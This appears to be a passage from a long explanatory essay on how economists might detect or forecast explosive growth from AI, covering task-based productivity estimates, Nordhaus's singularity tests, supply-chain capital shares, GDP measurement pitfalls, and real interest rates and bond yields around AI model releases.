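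Acemoglu's changes are small enough for the theorem to work. The exact formula gives 0.69 to 0.78 percent instead of 0.66. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the MIT Stone Center finds that multiplying the inputs gives 14.4 percent over six years, close to the full model's 13.4 percent. The tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's therefore comes from the inputs, which differ by factors of 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, and not from the theorem or economic theory.

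Experiments like the ones above inform only the third input, the cost saving. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's cost saving of 27 percent, their result would still be about seven times his. Most of the gap comes from how many tasks AI can do and how many of those are worth automating, and a trial of one tool in one job doesn't measure either. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for profitable automation comes from a study of computer vision, which covers work like inspecting products by camera rather than the writing and programming that language models do.

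### What the multiplication leaves out

Acemoglu's share of tasks is also fixed for ten years at what AI could do in 2023. It comes from a project in which GPT-4 and human judges rated how much a language model could help with each task in an official list of American occupations. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called this a single data point about GPT-4 and noted that nobody had repeated the exercise for later models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the same ratings to decide which jobs in the payroll data are exposed. Repeating the ratings for each generation of models would make them much more useful, because researchers could see how quickly the share grows.

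Acemoglu thinks the experiments err in the other direction, by overstating the savings from AI. AI Frontiers explains his distinction between easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, and hard ones, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough. Experimenters tend to study easy tasks because they need something to measure. On hard tasks, AI may learn only to imitate the average person, so the savings would be smaller. This worry about external validity is reasonable, but it depends on a claim about how AI learns, and later models have already done well on some tasks with no simple path to the answer, including research mathematics. However, it is much easier to check an answer in mathematics than a decision such as whom to hire.

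The formula counts savings on existing work but leaves out new work. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with no AI policy told Humlum and Vestergaard that chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, compared with about 17 percent at workplaces that actively promoted the tools. Some of these tasks, like drafting new kinds of content, may add to output, while others, like checking what the AI wrote, are partly overhead from using it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which compares occupations across European countries, detects no effect of early adoption on whether workers report gaining or losing tasks. New tasks could matter a lot, but the evidence so far is too limited to estimate how much.

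The estimate also leaves out how the wider economy adjusts. Hulten's theorem assumes that displaced workers find equally productive work elsewhere at no cost, so the estimate is too high if they spend years unemployed. The theorem also ignores the extra machines that firms buy when AI makes investment more profitable, and any help that AI gives to research. These two effects are the main causes of growth in the explosive growth models, so this calculation could not have predicted explosive growth whatever the experiments had found.

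The hardest assumption to repair is that tasks are separable, so that AI can take over one without affecting the others. Trammell's counterexample comes from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who helped to produce the GPT-4 ratings. Mishkin had to email Trammell about the limits of task-based models, and then discuss them with him in more detail on a video call. A language model could perhaps have written the email faster and better, but Mishkin wrote it herself because studying the AI's version and remembering its choice of terms before the call would have taken longer.

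Suppose a job consists of equal amounts of these two tasks. A researcher who rates them separately finds that AI can do half of the job, and predicts that the worker can get through twice as many calls. The actual gain is zero, because the worker still needs to know what was in the email. If a later model can also handle the call, no human needs to know this, and AI can take over the whole job at once.

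Trammell draws three conclusions about forecasts that add up the gains from AI task by task. The gains may arrive later than these forecasts predict, because AI must first master a whole group of connected tasks, and they may then arrive more suddenly. They may also be larger, because an AI system can keep far more related work in a single memory than a person can. Writing an email, for example, prepares someone for the related call, but one person can handle only a limited number of emails and calls in a day.

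A trial that finds no gain from an AI that writes emails is correct about that AI, but it's a poor guide to one that can also take phone calls. A disappointing trial doesn't always mean that a jump in gains is coming, though, since some sets of connected tasks may include one that AI can't do for decades. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test AI on whole jobs or projects and repeat the test as models improve.

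### Experiments on AI research

Joel Becker (joelbkr), who led the first METR trial, is among the strongest critics of ordinary studies of AI at work. He argues that studies of "yesterday's AI" are "very much not first-order" and that economists should measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This makes sense if explosive growth would start in AI research, because the growth models are very sensitive to the feedback from AI to that research.

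Becker wants more trials of AI on real technical work, though he admits that it is very hard to get informative estimates from them. He also suggests giving people and AI systems the same open-ended technical problems, with similar budgets, and having experts judge the results.

Such a comparison could bear on the argument about computing power. Even if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right and extra researchers cannot replace chips at all, better researchers might need fewer experiments. If AI systems chose experiments well enough to reach a result with half as many, a laboratory would benefit as much as if it had twice as many chips.

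But such an improvement couldn't continue forever. If nine out of ten experiments at a laboratory are useless, choosing experiments perfectly would make its chips ten times as productive, but no more.

Research tasks are also connected, like the email and the call. An AI could choose experiments very well and still add little if it can't come up with new methods or recognise when its own results are wrong. So tests of whole projects are better evidence about acceleration than tests of single skills, although they are slower and cost more.

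A well-designed trial could check one of the theories' thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require research productivity to rise by 15 percent for each point on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a model that scores five points higher would make a research team about twice as productive. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams either its newest model or the previous one, with the same computing power, and compare their progress over several months. If the better model repeatedly made teams only 20 percent faster, self-sustaining acceleration would look unlikely for the time being. If it doubled their output, the case for expecting AI progress to accelerate would be much stronger, though weak links in the rest of the economy could still hold back growth.

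Such tests have to be repeated, because both the models and the tasks go out of date. If a model's training data included the discovery it is asked to rediscover, researchers cannot tell whether it would have made that discovery on its own. Outside researchers are especially likely to face this problem, since they mostly depend on published discoveries. AI companies have a steady supply of unpublished ones, and could ask each new model to find them again.

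## Which economic statistics would show a transformation coming?

Trials inside AI companies might show whether AI is speeding up its own development. If that speed-up transformed the whole economy, national statistics would eventually show it, and economists can track those without any company's cooperation. To do so, economists need to know which figures should move, in which direction and how early.

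### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a set of tests based on a simple growth model. Nordhaus defined a singularity as a point after which better computers make economic growth rise rapidly. Output in the model comes from workers and from "information capital", such as computers and software. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, information capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. At that elasticity, information capital easily replaces workers and helps to produce more information capital, so growth accelerates until it explodes after about 70 years.

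Growth isn't the only thing that changes in the model. By the time it passes 20 percent a year, for example, capital already earns 80 percent of income. The tests look for such changes in American data. These are the results in Nordhaus (2017), an earlier version of the paper:

| What should happen | Why | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise the scarcity of workers limits growth | Close to 1, but too uncertain to say |
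| Productivity growth rises | Fast-improving machines do more of the work | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines replace paid workers | Yes: by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Machines accumulate rapidly | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It improves faster than other capital | Yes, but slowly |
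| Productivity rises quickly in industries that use computers | Official figures may miss improvements in the computers themselves | No |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results in a straight line. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

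Linear extrapolation assumes a constant rate of change, though, so it is an odd way to predict when an acceleration will happen. If capital's share starts at 40 percent and rises by 0.47 points a year, it takes 85 years to reach 80 percent. If the yearly rise itself grows by 5 percent a year, it takes 34 years. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter also complained that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The tests are better at showing that no acceleration has begun than at predicting when one might begin.

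Wages are a poor indicator, because they can rise while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) study a competitive economy in which doubling every input doubles output. They prove that automation raises wages as long as labour's share is above a threshold that depends only on capital per worker.

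### The tests in 2026

Trammell updated the tests and added a few similar variables. In the 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he reported that they were "just as flat" as when Nordhaus measured them. Capital's share was already rising in Nordhaus's data, so he presumably meant that the old trends had not changed.

Trammell has since joined a larger effort, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows twelve American indicators and updates them monthly. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. In May it had rated two as strong, three as mild and seven as neutral, according to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation so far.

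The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the assets of private business. The mild ones are interest rates, electricity generation, the share of computing equipment in all business equipment, and the share of software in the combined stock of software and research. Output, total factor productivity, output per hour, total energy use and two measures of automation in supply chains are neutral.

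The lab rates an indicator as strong evidence if its actual value is higher than 95 percent of simulated values, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80 to 95 percent of them. To produce the simulations, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how the series might have fluctuated after 2019 if it had stayed around the trend's 2010 value. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997, with random swings of about a point. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level and would probably rate as strong evidence, even though its trend has not changed. Both indicators rated strong are long-running rises of this kind.

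The lab chose this rule because it regards a trend's persistence as evidence. That is reasonable if automation caused the trend. But Nordhaus warned that mismeasurement or housing might explain much of the rise in capital's share, and either would make the rise persist too. With twelve indicators, chance would put two or three in the mild or strong categories. Six are in those categories, but three of them concern computing equipment, software and research, so they aren't independent. None of the six directly measures growth.

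The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. It left out the elasticity and hidden productivity gains because nobody publishes timely, consistent estimates of them, and the ratio of capital to output because in theory it could rise or fall. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio rises because machines accumulate faster than output grows. But once machines do all the work and keep improving, each produces more and the ratio falls, which Nordhaus had counted as evidence against a singularity.

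### Following a dollar through the supply chain

A factory can look highly automated because its suppliers employ the workers. Trammell therefore uses the network-adjusted capital share, which is the share of customers' spending on a product that ultimately goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting the whole supply chain and setting taxes aside.

Suppose there are only two industries, chips and parts, which buy from each other. They spend each dollar of revenue as follows:

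| | Owners | Wages | Purchases from the other industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 cents | 10 cents | 50 cents |
| Parts | 10 cents | 70 cents | 20 cents |

The chip industry pays 40 cents of each dollar to its owners and 10 cents to its workers, so it looks almost fully automated when viewed alone. The other 50 cents goes to the parts makers, who pay 5 cents to their owners and 35 cents to their workers, and spend the last 10 cents on chips. The chip industry divides those 10 cents in the same way as the original dollar, and so on. Owners in the two industries receive 45 cents in the first round, 4.5 in the second, 0.45 in the third, and 50 cents in total, so the network-adjusted capital share of chips is 50 percent.

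There is a shortcut. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the network-adjusted capital shares of chips and parts, then

$$k_1=0.4+0.5\,k_2,\qquad k_2=0.1+0.2\,k_1$$

which gives $k_1=0.5$ and $k_2=0.2$. For many industries, economists solve the same kind of equations with a matrix. Let $c$ be the list of direct payments to owners per dollar of revenue, and $A$ the table of what each industry spends on the products of every other. The list of network-adjusted shares is then $k=(I-A)^{-1}c$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The necessary tables already exist for the United States and other rich countries.

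If the chip makers now replace all their workers and the 10 cents of wages goes to owners, the share rises only from 50 to 61 percent, because people still work to make the parts. It reaches 100 percent only when no one anywhere in the supply chain works for pay. Production could then continue without people, as in the models where full automation makes growth explosive.

Trammell told Epoch AI that the share for American semiconductors was about 50 percent and had "always been 50-50". The semiconductor figures come out only every five years, so they are always out of date. The Stanford lab uses a broader category, electronics, and finds that its share is flat or slightly falling in 2026. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

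This is fairly good evidence that no important supply chain in the United States is close to running without people. It is weaker evidence about what is possible because, as Trammell notes, he used only American data, and Japan has automated more in many industries. The measure also counts profits as capital income, so if a chip company with no serious rivals raised its prices, the share would rise without any new automation.

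### Early signs and late signs

Trammell compares watching such statistics to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. These statistics would show a transformation especially late if AI first improved rapidly inside AI companies and only later affected other industries. National accounts would record the early stage mainly as spending on staff, chips and electricity.

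Even a new product that sells extremely well takes time to affect total output. Suppose people spend 0.1 percent of GDP on a new AI service, and the quantity they buy doubles every year at a constant price. The service adds about 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. BEA recently revised its estimate of growth in a single quarter by 0.9 points, and the service doesn't add more than that until the fifth year, when it adds 1.6.

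Measures of AI itself can change much earlier than economic statistics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR analysed the loss of OpenAI's base models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, and no economic series has shown a similar change.

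METR's result supports the claim that AI progress is accelerating, but it doesn't settle the dispute about growth. A lower loss means better prediction, which still has to make AI more useful. Economists such as Moll and Imas have doubts about the later steps, from more useful AI to higher growth.

Prices may be a useful sign because they can fall years before firms reorganise to take advantage of them. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose watching the rental price of AI capital, which is what a firm pays to use a given amount of AI capability for a period. A trial version of their price index suggests that AI will spread widely. Their estimates of how firms respond to prices are less encouraging, and are consistent with firms having invested too little in reorganising and weak links limiting the gains.

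Another suggested indicator is the share of income that goes to AI capital, but official statistics distort it. If a hospital buys its own AI system, the accounts treat it as an investment that earns a return at the hospital. If the hospital rents AI through the cloud, the payment counts as a running cost, and the return appears as profit in the software industry. AI could therefore spread through hospitals while the statistics seemed to show only that software companies were doing well. A few AI companies also account for most of the investment, so national figures may reflect those companies more than the firms that use AI.

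### Why output itself may mislead

GDP growth seems the obvious final test, but real GDP is a less solid measure than it looks. Statisticians can't add up haircuts and laptops directly, so they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If $s_i$ is that share and $g_i$ is the growth in the quantity of product $i$, then over a short period

$$\text{growth}\approx\sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

New products enter GDP with tiny weights because few people can afford them. As they get cheaper, people buy so much more that total spending on them rises. Once people have nearly all they want, spending falls even as the quantity keeps growing. Food went through this cycle long ago. Trammell infers that GDP mostly reflects products in the middle of the cycle.

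Suppose the price of the AI service in the example halves every time the quantity doubles. Spending on it then stays at about 0.1 percent of GDP, and it adds only about 0.1 points to growth each year. After ten years people use a thousand times as much of it, but the growth statistics have barely changed.

Trammell points out that this could continue even after machines do all the work. One product after another could become almost free, while people spent most of their money on newer things that machines could not yet make cheaply. He would be surprised if this held growth near today's rate forever, but thinks measured growth could plausibly stay modest for a while as the world became "remarkably different".

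A product's share of the economy doesn't always shrink when the product becomes more abundant. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026, Trammell and Alex Imas discussed how computing's share of the economy has fallen even as the number of transistors has grown enormously. But Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had appeared. Demand had apparently grown faster than supply because people had found new uses for computing.

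A stranger problem is that measured growth depends on the order in which changes occur. Statisticians update the weights every year and multiply the yearly growth rates together, a method called chain-weighting. In an economy that produces only music and sport, music lovers might have most of the money at first, so that 80 percent of spending goes on music. Later the money passes to sports fans, and 80 percent goes on sport. Over the whole period, the quantity of each doubles.

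If music doubles while music lovers are rich, and sport doubles after the money has passed to sport lovers, both increases get a large weight. Measured output then triples under the formula used for American GDP, which averages growth at each year's old and new prices. If sport doubles first and music second, both increases get a small weight, and measured output rises by only a third. The two histories start and end with the same products, prices and distribution of money.

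Trammell says that, depending on the order of events, measured growth between two given points could be any number, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each product however rich they become. In ordinary times the spending weights used to measure growth change slowly, so the order probably matters little. It could matter a great deal in a transformation that quickly changed what people bought and who had money.

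### What would refute a forecast of explosive growth?

These problems give forecasters an excuse: someone who predicted growth of 30 percent and saw 3 percent could say that the transformation had happened but was not reflected in GDP. This excuse is easier to make because many of the models have only one final product. Output in such a model is the quantity of that product, which has no exact counterpart in an economy where the products keep changing.

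The forecasts are still refutable if forecasters say in advance what they mean. A forecast of growth in real GDP, as BEA measures it, is wrong if BEA's figures stay far below it, even if life has changed in other ways. Someone who expects a transformation that GDP might miss should predict another outcome, such as the network-adjusted capital share of electronics passing 90 percent by a certain date, or electricity generation doubling within five years. They should also say which combination of results would make them give up the theory, because some of a dozen indicators will usually move as predicted.

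Sceptics need to make similar commitments. If growth reached 10 percent, they could attribute it to a temporary boom in building data centres, unless they had said beforehand how long such growth would have to last to change their minds.

The Stanford lab's tracker uses a fixed rule, which makes it hard to reinterpret an indicator after the fact, though the lab chose the rule when most of the data already existed. The lab also doesn't say how many strong indicators would amount to a transformation, or by when they should appear.

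### Coyle's objection

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that in most of this work, economists study how AI could raise productivity but rarely ask what people will want the extra output for. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people still care about, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved a problem cheaply. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent.

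Coyle expects AI to follow the same path, while value moves to human relationships, trust and things made by hand. This is a good reason not to measure transformation by the size of the AI industry, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow. Electricity's share of GDP is small today, but the economy grew enormously as people found uses for it. If AI solved many valued problems in quick succession, growth could be fast even if each solution soon came to make up little of GDP.

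Coyle's prediction about relationships matters more for the indicators. If people in a highly automated economy spent most of their money on services from other people, capital's share of income could fall, and a test based on a rising share would miss the change. Trammell agrees that the effect on capital's share is ambiguous in theory, but he expects the share to rise. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once horses, yogurt and yurts are plentiful, people will spend all their money on singers. But people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

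In an experiment by Imas and his colleagues, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more when a person had made it than when AI had. Bids for the human-made print fell a lot when it was one of 500 copies instead of the only one, while bids for the AI-made print did not change. The extra value of human work may therefore depend on a personal connection that few jobs provide, though Imas says economists lack the data to know how many do. He proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a person doing each part of it, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis after machines have done everything else.

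## Can financial markets decide the question?

National statistics record what people have already produced and bought, while interest rates depend partly on what people expect. If investors expect economic growth to speed up sharply soon, rates should rise before output does. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes using long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to judge how soon transformative AI will arrive.

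### Why people who expect riches save less

Someone who expects to inherit a fortune next year has little reason to save today. If everyone expected to be much richer soon, many people would want to borrow and few would want to lend, so real interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. Rates would also rise if everyone expected to die soon, because people would have little reason to save for a future they didn't expect to see. Real interest rates should therefore be high today if people expect AI to make them much richer or kill them soon.

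To put a number on this, suppose that a person consumes $C_0$ this year and expects to consume $C_1$ next year. Let $u'(C)$ be the value of one more dollar of consumption to someone who already consumes $C$. Saving a dollar costs the person $u'(C_0)$ now. With a real interest rate of $r$, it brings $1+r$ dollars next year, each worth $u'(C_1)$, which the person discounts by a rate of impatience, $\rho$. If the benefit exceeded the cost, the person would save more, and if it fell short, the person would save less. At the point of balance,

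$$u'(C_0)=\frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\,u'(C_1)$$

Economists usually assume that $u'(C)=C^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If $\gamma$ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows at rate $g$, the equation becomes $1+r=(1+\rho)(1+g)^{\gamma}$. Taking logarithms, and treating all the rates as continuously compounded, gives

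$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\gamma$ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. A risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience. If people thought humanity had a 5 percent chance of dying out each year, the rate would be about 5 percentage points higher.

### Expected growth and actual rates

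Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. Chow and colleagues compared these yields with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. When forecasters expected a country's GDP to grow one percentage point faster, its real rate was about 0.6 points higher on average. With a less direct measure of real rates, available for many more countries, the difference was 0.2 points. In comparisons of changes over time, a one-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates.

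This supports the direction of the argument but is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Expected growth accounted for at most 27 percent of the variation in real rates and at most 10 percent of the variation in their changes. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, whereas the argument about AI concerns a jump of 28 points. Their results were mostly similar with those cases included. They planned a causal test using patent announcements but had not finished it. Other economists have found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues reply that much of the earlier work measured expected inflation badly, by extrapolating past inflation.

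The real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is almost what the formula gives for growth of 2 percent, but the match is probably luck. The formula would have given the same rate in late 2021, when long-term real rates were below zero, so something other than expected growth must be able to move rates by about three points.

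### What a one-point rise could mean

Investors are unlikely to be certain about explosive growth, so the more useful question is how a *chance* of it affects rates. Suppose they think that growth will be 30 percent a year from now on with some probability, and 2 percent otherwise. Averaging the value of a future dollar over the two cases, with the same $\rho$ and $\gamma$ as before, gives these real rates:

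| Chance of explosive growth | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 21.7% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 31.0% | 31.0% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth raises the ten-year real interest rate by only one percentage point, because people save mainly for the case in which they don't become rich, and that case is still very likely. Real rates of 3 percent are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't almost certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

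In *Basil Halperin*, a 2026 podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Halperin to say what would change his mind. At the time, the real rate was about 1.8 percent on ten-year bonds and 2.6 percent on 30-year bonds. Halperin said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if rates rose by another percentage point. The ten-year rate has since risen by slightly more than a percentage point.

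Analysts disagree about why long-term yields have risen. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of a one-point rise is 0.2 points. In the formula, that could mean investors expect growth to be 0.2 points higher, which would fit the sceptics' view. It could equally mean they see a 2 percent chance of explosive growth over the next ten years.

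AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects to become rich. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and they compete with governments for the same savings. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that real yields across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade as technology companies and governments sold more bonds. This borrowing shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker belief than expecting the whole economy to grow by 30 percent a year.

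The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits instead. Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats this as a natural experiment showing that AI had not been pushing yields up. But *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes another AI scare three weeks earlier, when yields dropped despite high inflation figures that would normally have raised them. These opposite results settle very little, especially since frightened shareholders often move their money into bonds whatever they think about growth.

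### Bond yields around model releases

Looking at many pieces of AI news should help, because the effects of unrelated events will tend to cancel out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model. They measured how American bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates.

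Long-term yields typically *fell* by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower until the end of the window. A change this large occurred around random dates only about 4 percent of the time for 30-year bonds, but 15 percent of the time for ten-year bonds. The fall began a few days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had tried the models early.

Andrews and Farboodi treat the release dates as close to random, which is plausible because laboratories probably don't schedule releases around the bond market. But with only 15 dates, other news could affect the result, and one release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The result holds when any single date is dropped, at least at many points in the window, but it is much stronger in 2023 than in 2024. With the 2024 releases alone, the fall is no longer statistically significant by the end of the window.

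If the releases did cause the fall, the savings formula allows three explanations. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, they may have become less certain about growth and saved more as a precaution, or they may have lowered the probability of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call the extreme outcomes "doom", meaning extinction, and "bliss", meaning growth so fast that nothing is scarce. A lower probability of either would affect bond prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worthless in both.

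The effects of uncertainty about growth accumulate over time, so an increase in it should affect long-term yields more than short-term ones. Yields at different horizons fell by similar amounts, so Andrews and Farboodi doubt that uncertainty explains the result. In their model, the average release could have lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.2 percentage points. If $\gamma$ is 1, it could instead have lowered expected growth by the same amount, or there could have been a mixture of the two.

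These are large effects. Fifteen cuts of 0.2 points add up to about 3 points, which is more than the normal growth rate of the American economy, although some of the windows overlap, so this sum may overstate the total. It's also odd that yields moved in the same direction so often, because well-informed investors should be pleasantly surprised by some models and disappointed by others. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves in both directions, but the moves were of ordinary size and mostly downward. Either investors kept making the same mistake, or something else lowered yields around those dates, or the pattern is partly luck.

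Disappointment with the models doesn't fit well either, because users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their forecasts for a weak form of general AI around the same releases. Investors might have been impressed by the technology but pessimistic about what it would do to people's incomes. The gap between corporate and government yields hardly changed, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that investors expected AI to raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. That should have widened the gap by lowering government yields relative to corporate ones.

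### Two assumptions in one test

In the first version of their argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that either transformative AI is probably decades away or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. A third possibility is that investors do expect it but the savings formula is wrong. Any test based on prices relies on both an assumption about what investors know and a model of how their beliefs affect prices. If the test fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which of the two is wrong, which economists call the joint-hypothesis problem.

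The formula's weakest point is that it treats the economy as one person, who receives all the gains from AI. Suppose instead that over the next ten years, each person has a 50 percent chance of quadrupling their income and a 50 percent chance of losing half of it, and cannot insure against the loss. Average income then grows by 8.4 percent a year. If everyone were sure of getting the average, the real interest rate would be about 9.5 percent. But people who might lose half of their income want to save in case they do. When $\gamma$ is 1, this outweighs the effect of the possible gains, and the real rate falls to about −0.2 percent.

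The economist Caleb Maresca obtained a similar result in a full model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In an earlier model (Maresca 2025), households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and their expectation of AI raises interest rates. Expecting transformative AI can therefore move rates in either direction, depending on how people think the gains will be shared.

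Demand for insurance also affects stock prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. AI stocks pay out more after the leap, so they insure households against it, but only partly, because households cannot invest in AI companies that are private or don't exist yet. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI stocks in the model cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks do. High prices for AI stocks could therefore reflect households' fear of becoming poorer as well as optimism about AI.

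AI agents wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface, where Chen points out that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as stated. That proposition is about whether households would block AI development and doesn't affect the result on share prices.

Households in Chen's model are very averse to losses ($\gamma$ is 4), so a dollar is worth about three times as much to them after the leap. Under the savings formula, a 1 percent yearly chance of such a loss would lower the safe real rate by about 2 percentage points, while a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it by only 1 point. Because these effects can offset each other, interest rates could stay the same even if investors were thinking about AI constantly.

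Chow and colleagues themselves accept that enough uncertainty about growth could lower rates, and that rates might not respond if new products kept extra money valuable however rich people became. They still prefer interest rates to share prices, because extinction would make shares worthless, governments might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be publicly listed. Faster growth would also raise both future dividends and the interest rate at which investors discount them, which have opposite effects on a share's value. These effects cancel if $\gamma$ is 1, but if $\gamma$ is higher, faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to their dividends.

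### Are investors informed?

Fradkin doubted that investors would become convinced of explosive growth before other statistics made it obvious. If he is right, interest rates would be a late signal. Halperin replied that wages change only after the technology exists, while long-term rates change as soon as people expect it. He also said that not everyone has to be convinced, because prices should reflect something like an average of people's beliefs weighted by their wealth. On that view, a few thousand well-informed AI researchers would have little influence on interest rates unless they persuaded people with much more money.

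Investors who expect transformative AI to raise real interest rates could try to profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose by one point, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would fall by about a quarter, and these investors would do very well. But the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, so someone who correctly expected transformative AI in 2040 could still run out of money in 2030.

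Halperin's forecast is hard to reconcile with bond prices. He gives a 10 to 15 percent chance of things getting "really crazy" before 2030 and a 50 to 80 percent chance of something similar between 2035 and 2050. If "really crazy" means growth of 30 percent a year, then under the savings formula even the low end of those ranges should raise the 30-year real interest rate by almost 3 percentage points. Yet he described the actual rate as only slightly elevated. He told Benzell and Fradkin that his forecast rests mainly on other evidence, such as trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. He uses interest rates as a "sanity check", chiefly on the shortest timelines, and refused to convert them into probabilities.

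Halperin also stressed that the argument concerns only extinction or growth of around 30 percent. This persuaded Benzell, who had at first called the argument "so dumb" because AI could automate most jobs without raising interest rates much. The test does not cover that scenario, even though such an economy would be very different from today's.

A prediction market on AI itself would avoid some of these problems. Halperin complained that no long-term market on advanced AI exists, and said he regularly looks for one on very high GDP growth without success. The best he had found was a contract on whether AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Part of the difficulty is defining the event precisely enough to decide who has won.

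The price of even a perfectly defined contract would be hard to interpret. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in 2040 if growth has exceeded 20 percent in any year by then, and investors put the chance of that at 50 percent. If they expect to be ten times richer in that case, a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to them ($\gamma$ is 1 again). The contract would then cost about 9 percent as much as a safe promise of a dollar in 2040, and anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that investors thought explosive growth very unlikely. If most people instead expected to lose their jobs in that case, they would buy the contract as insurance, and its price would overstate the probability.

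### From beliefs to theories

If real interest rates rose to 10 percent and everyone agreed that AI was the reason, economists would learn that many investors expected explosive growth or extinction. They still wouldn't know whether the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 1, because investors haven't seen an automated economy either. Investors would have formed their views from AI's progress and the same models that economists are arguing about.

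Low interest rates are just as hard to trace back to a theory. One investor might expect AI to do all office work by 2030 but think that weak links will keep growth at 3 percent. Another might accept the GATE model's equations but expect the necessary AI to arrive only in 2070. Both could buy the same 30-year bond at the same price, although they disagree about when the AI will arrive and how much it will raise growth.

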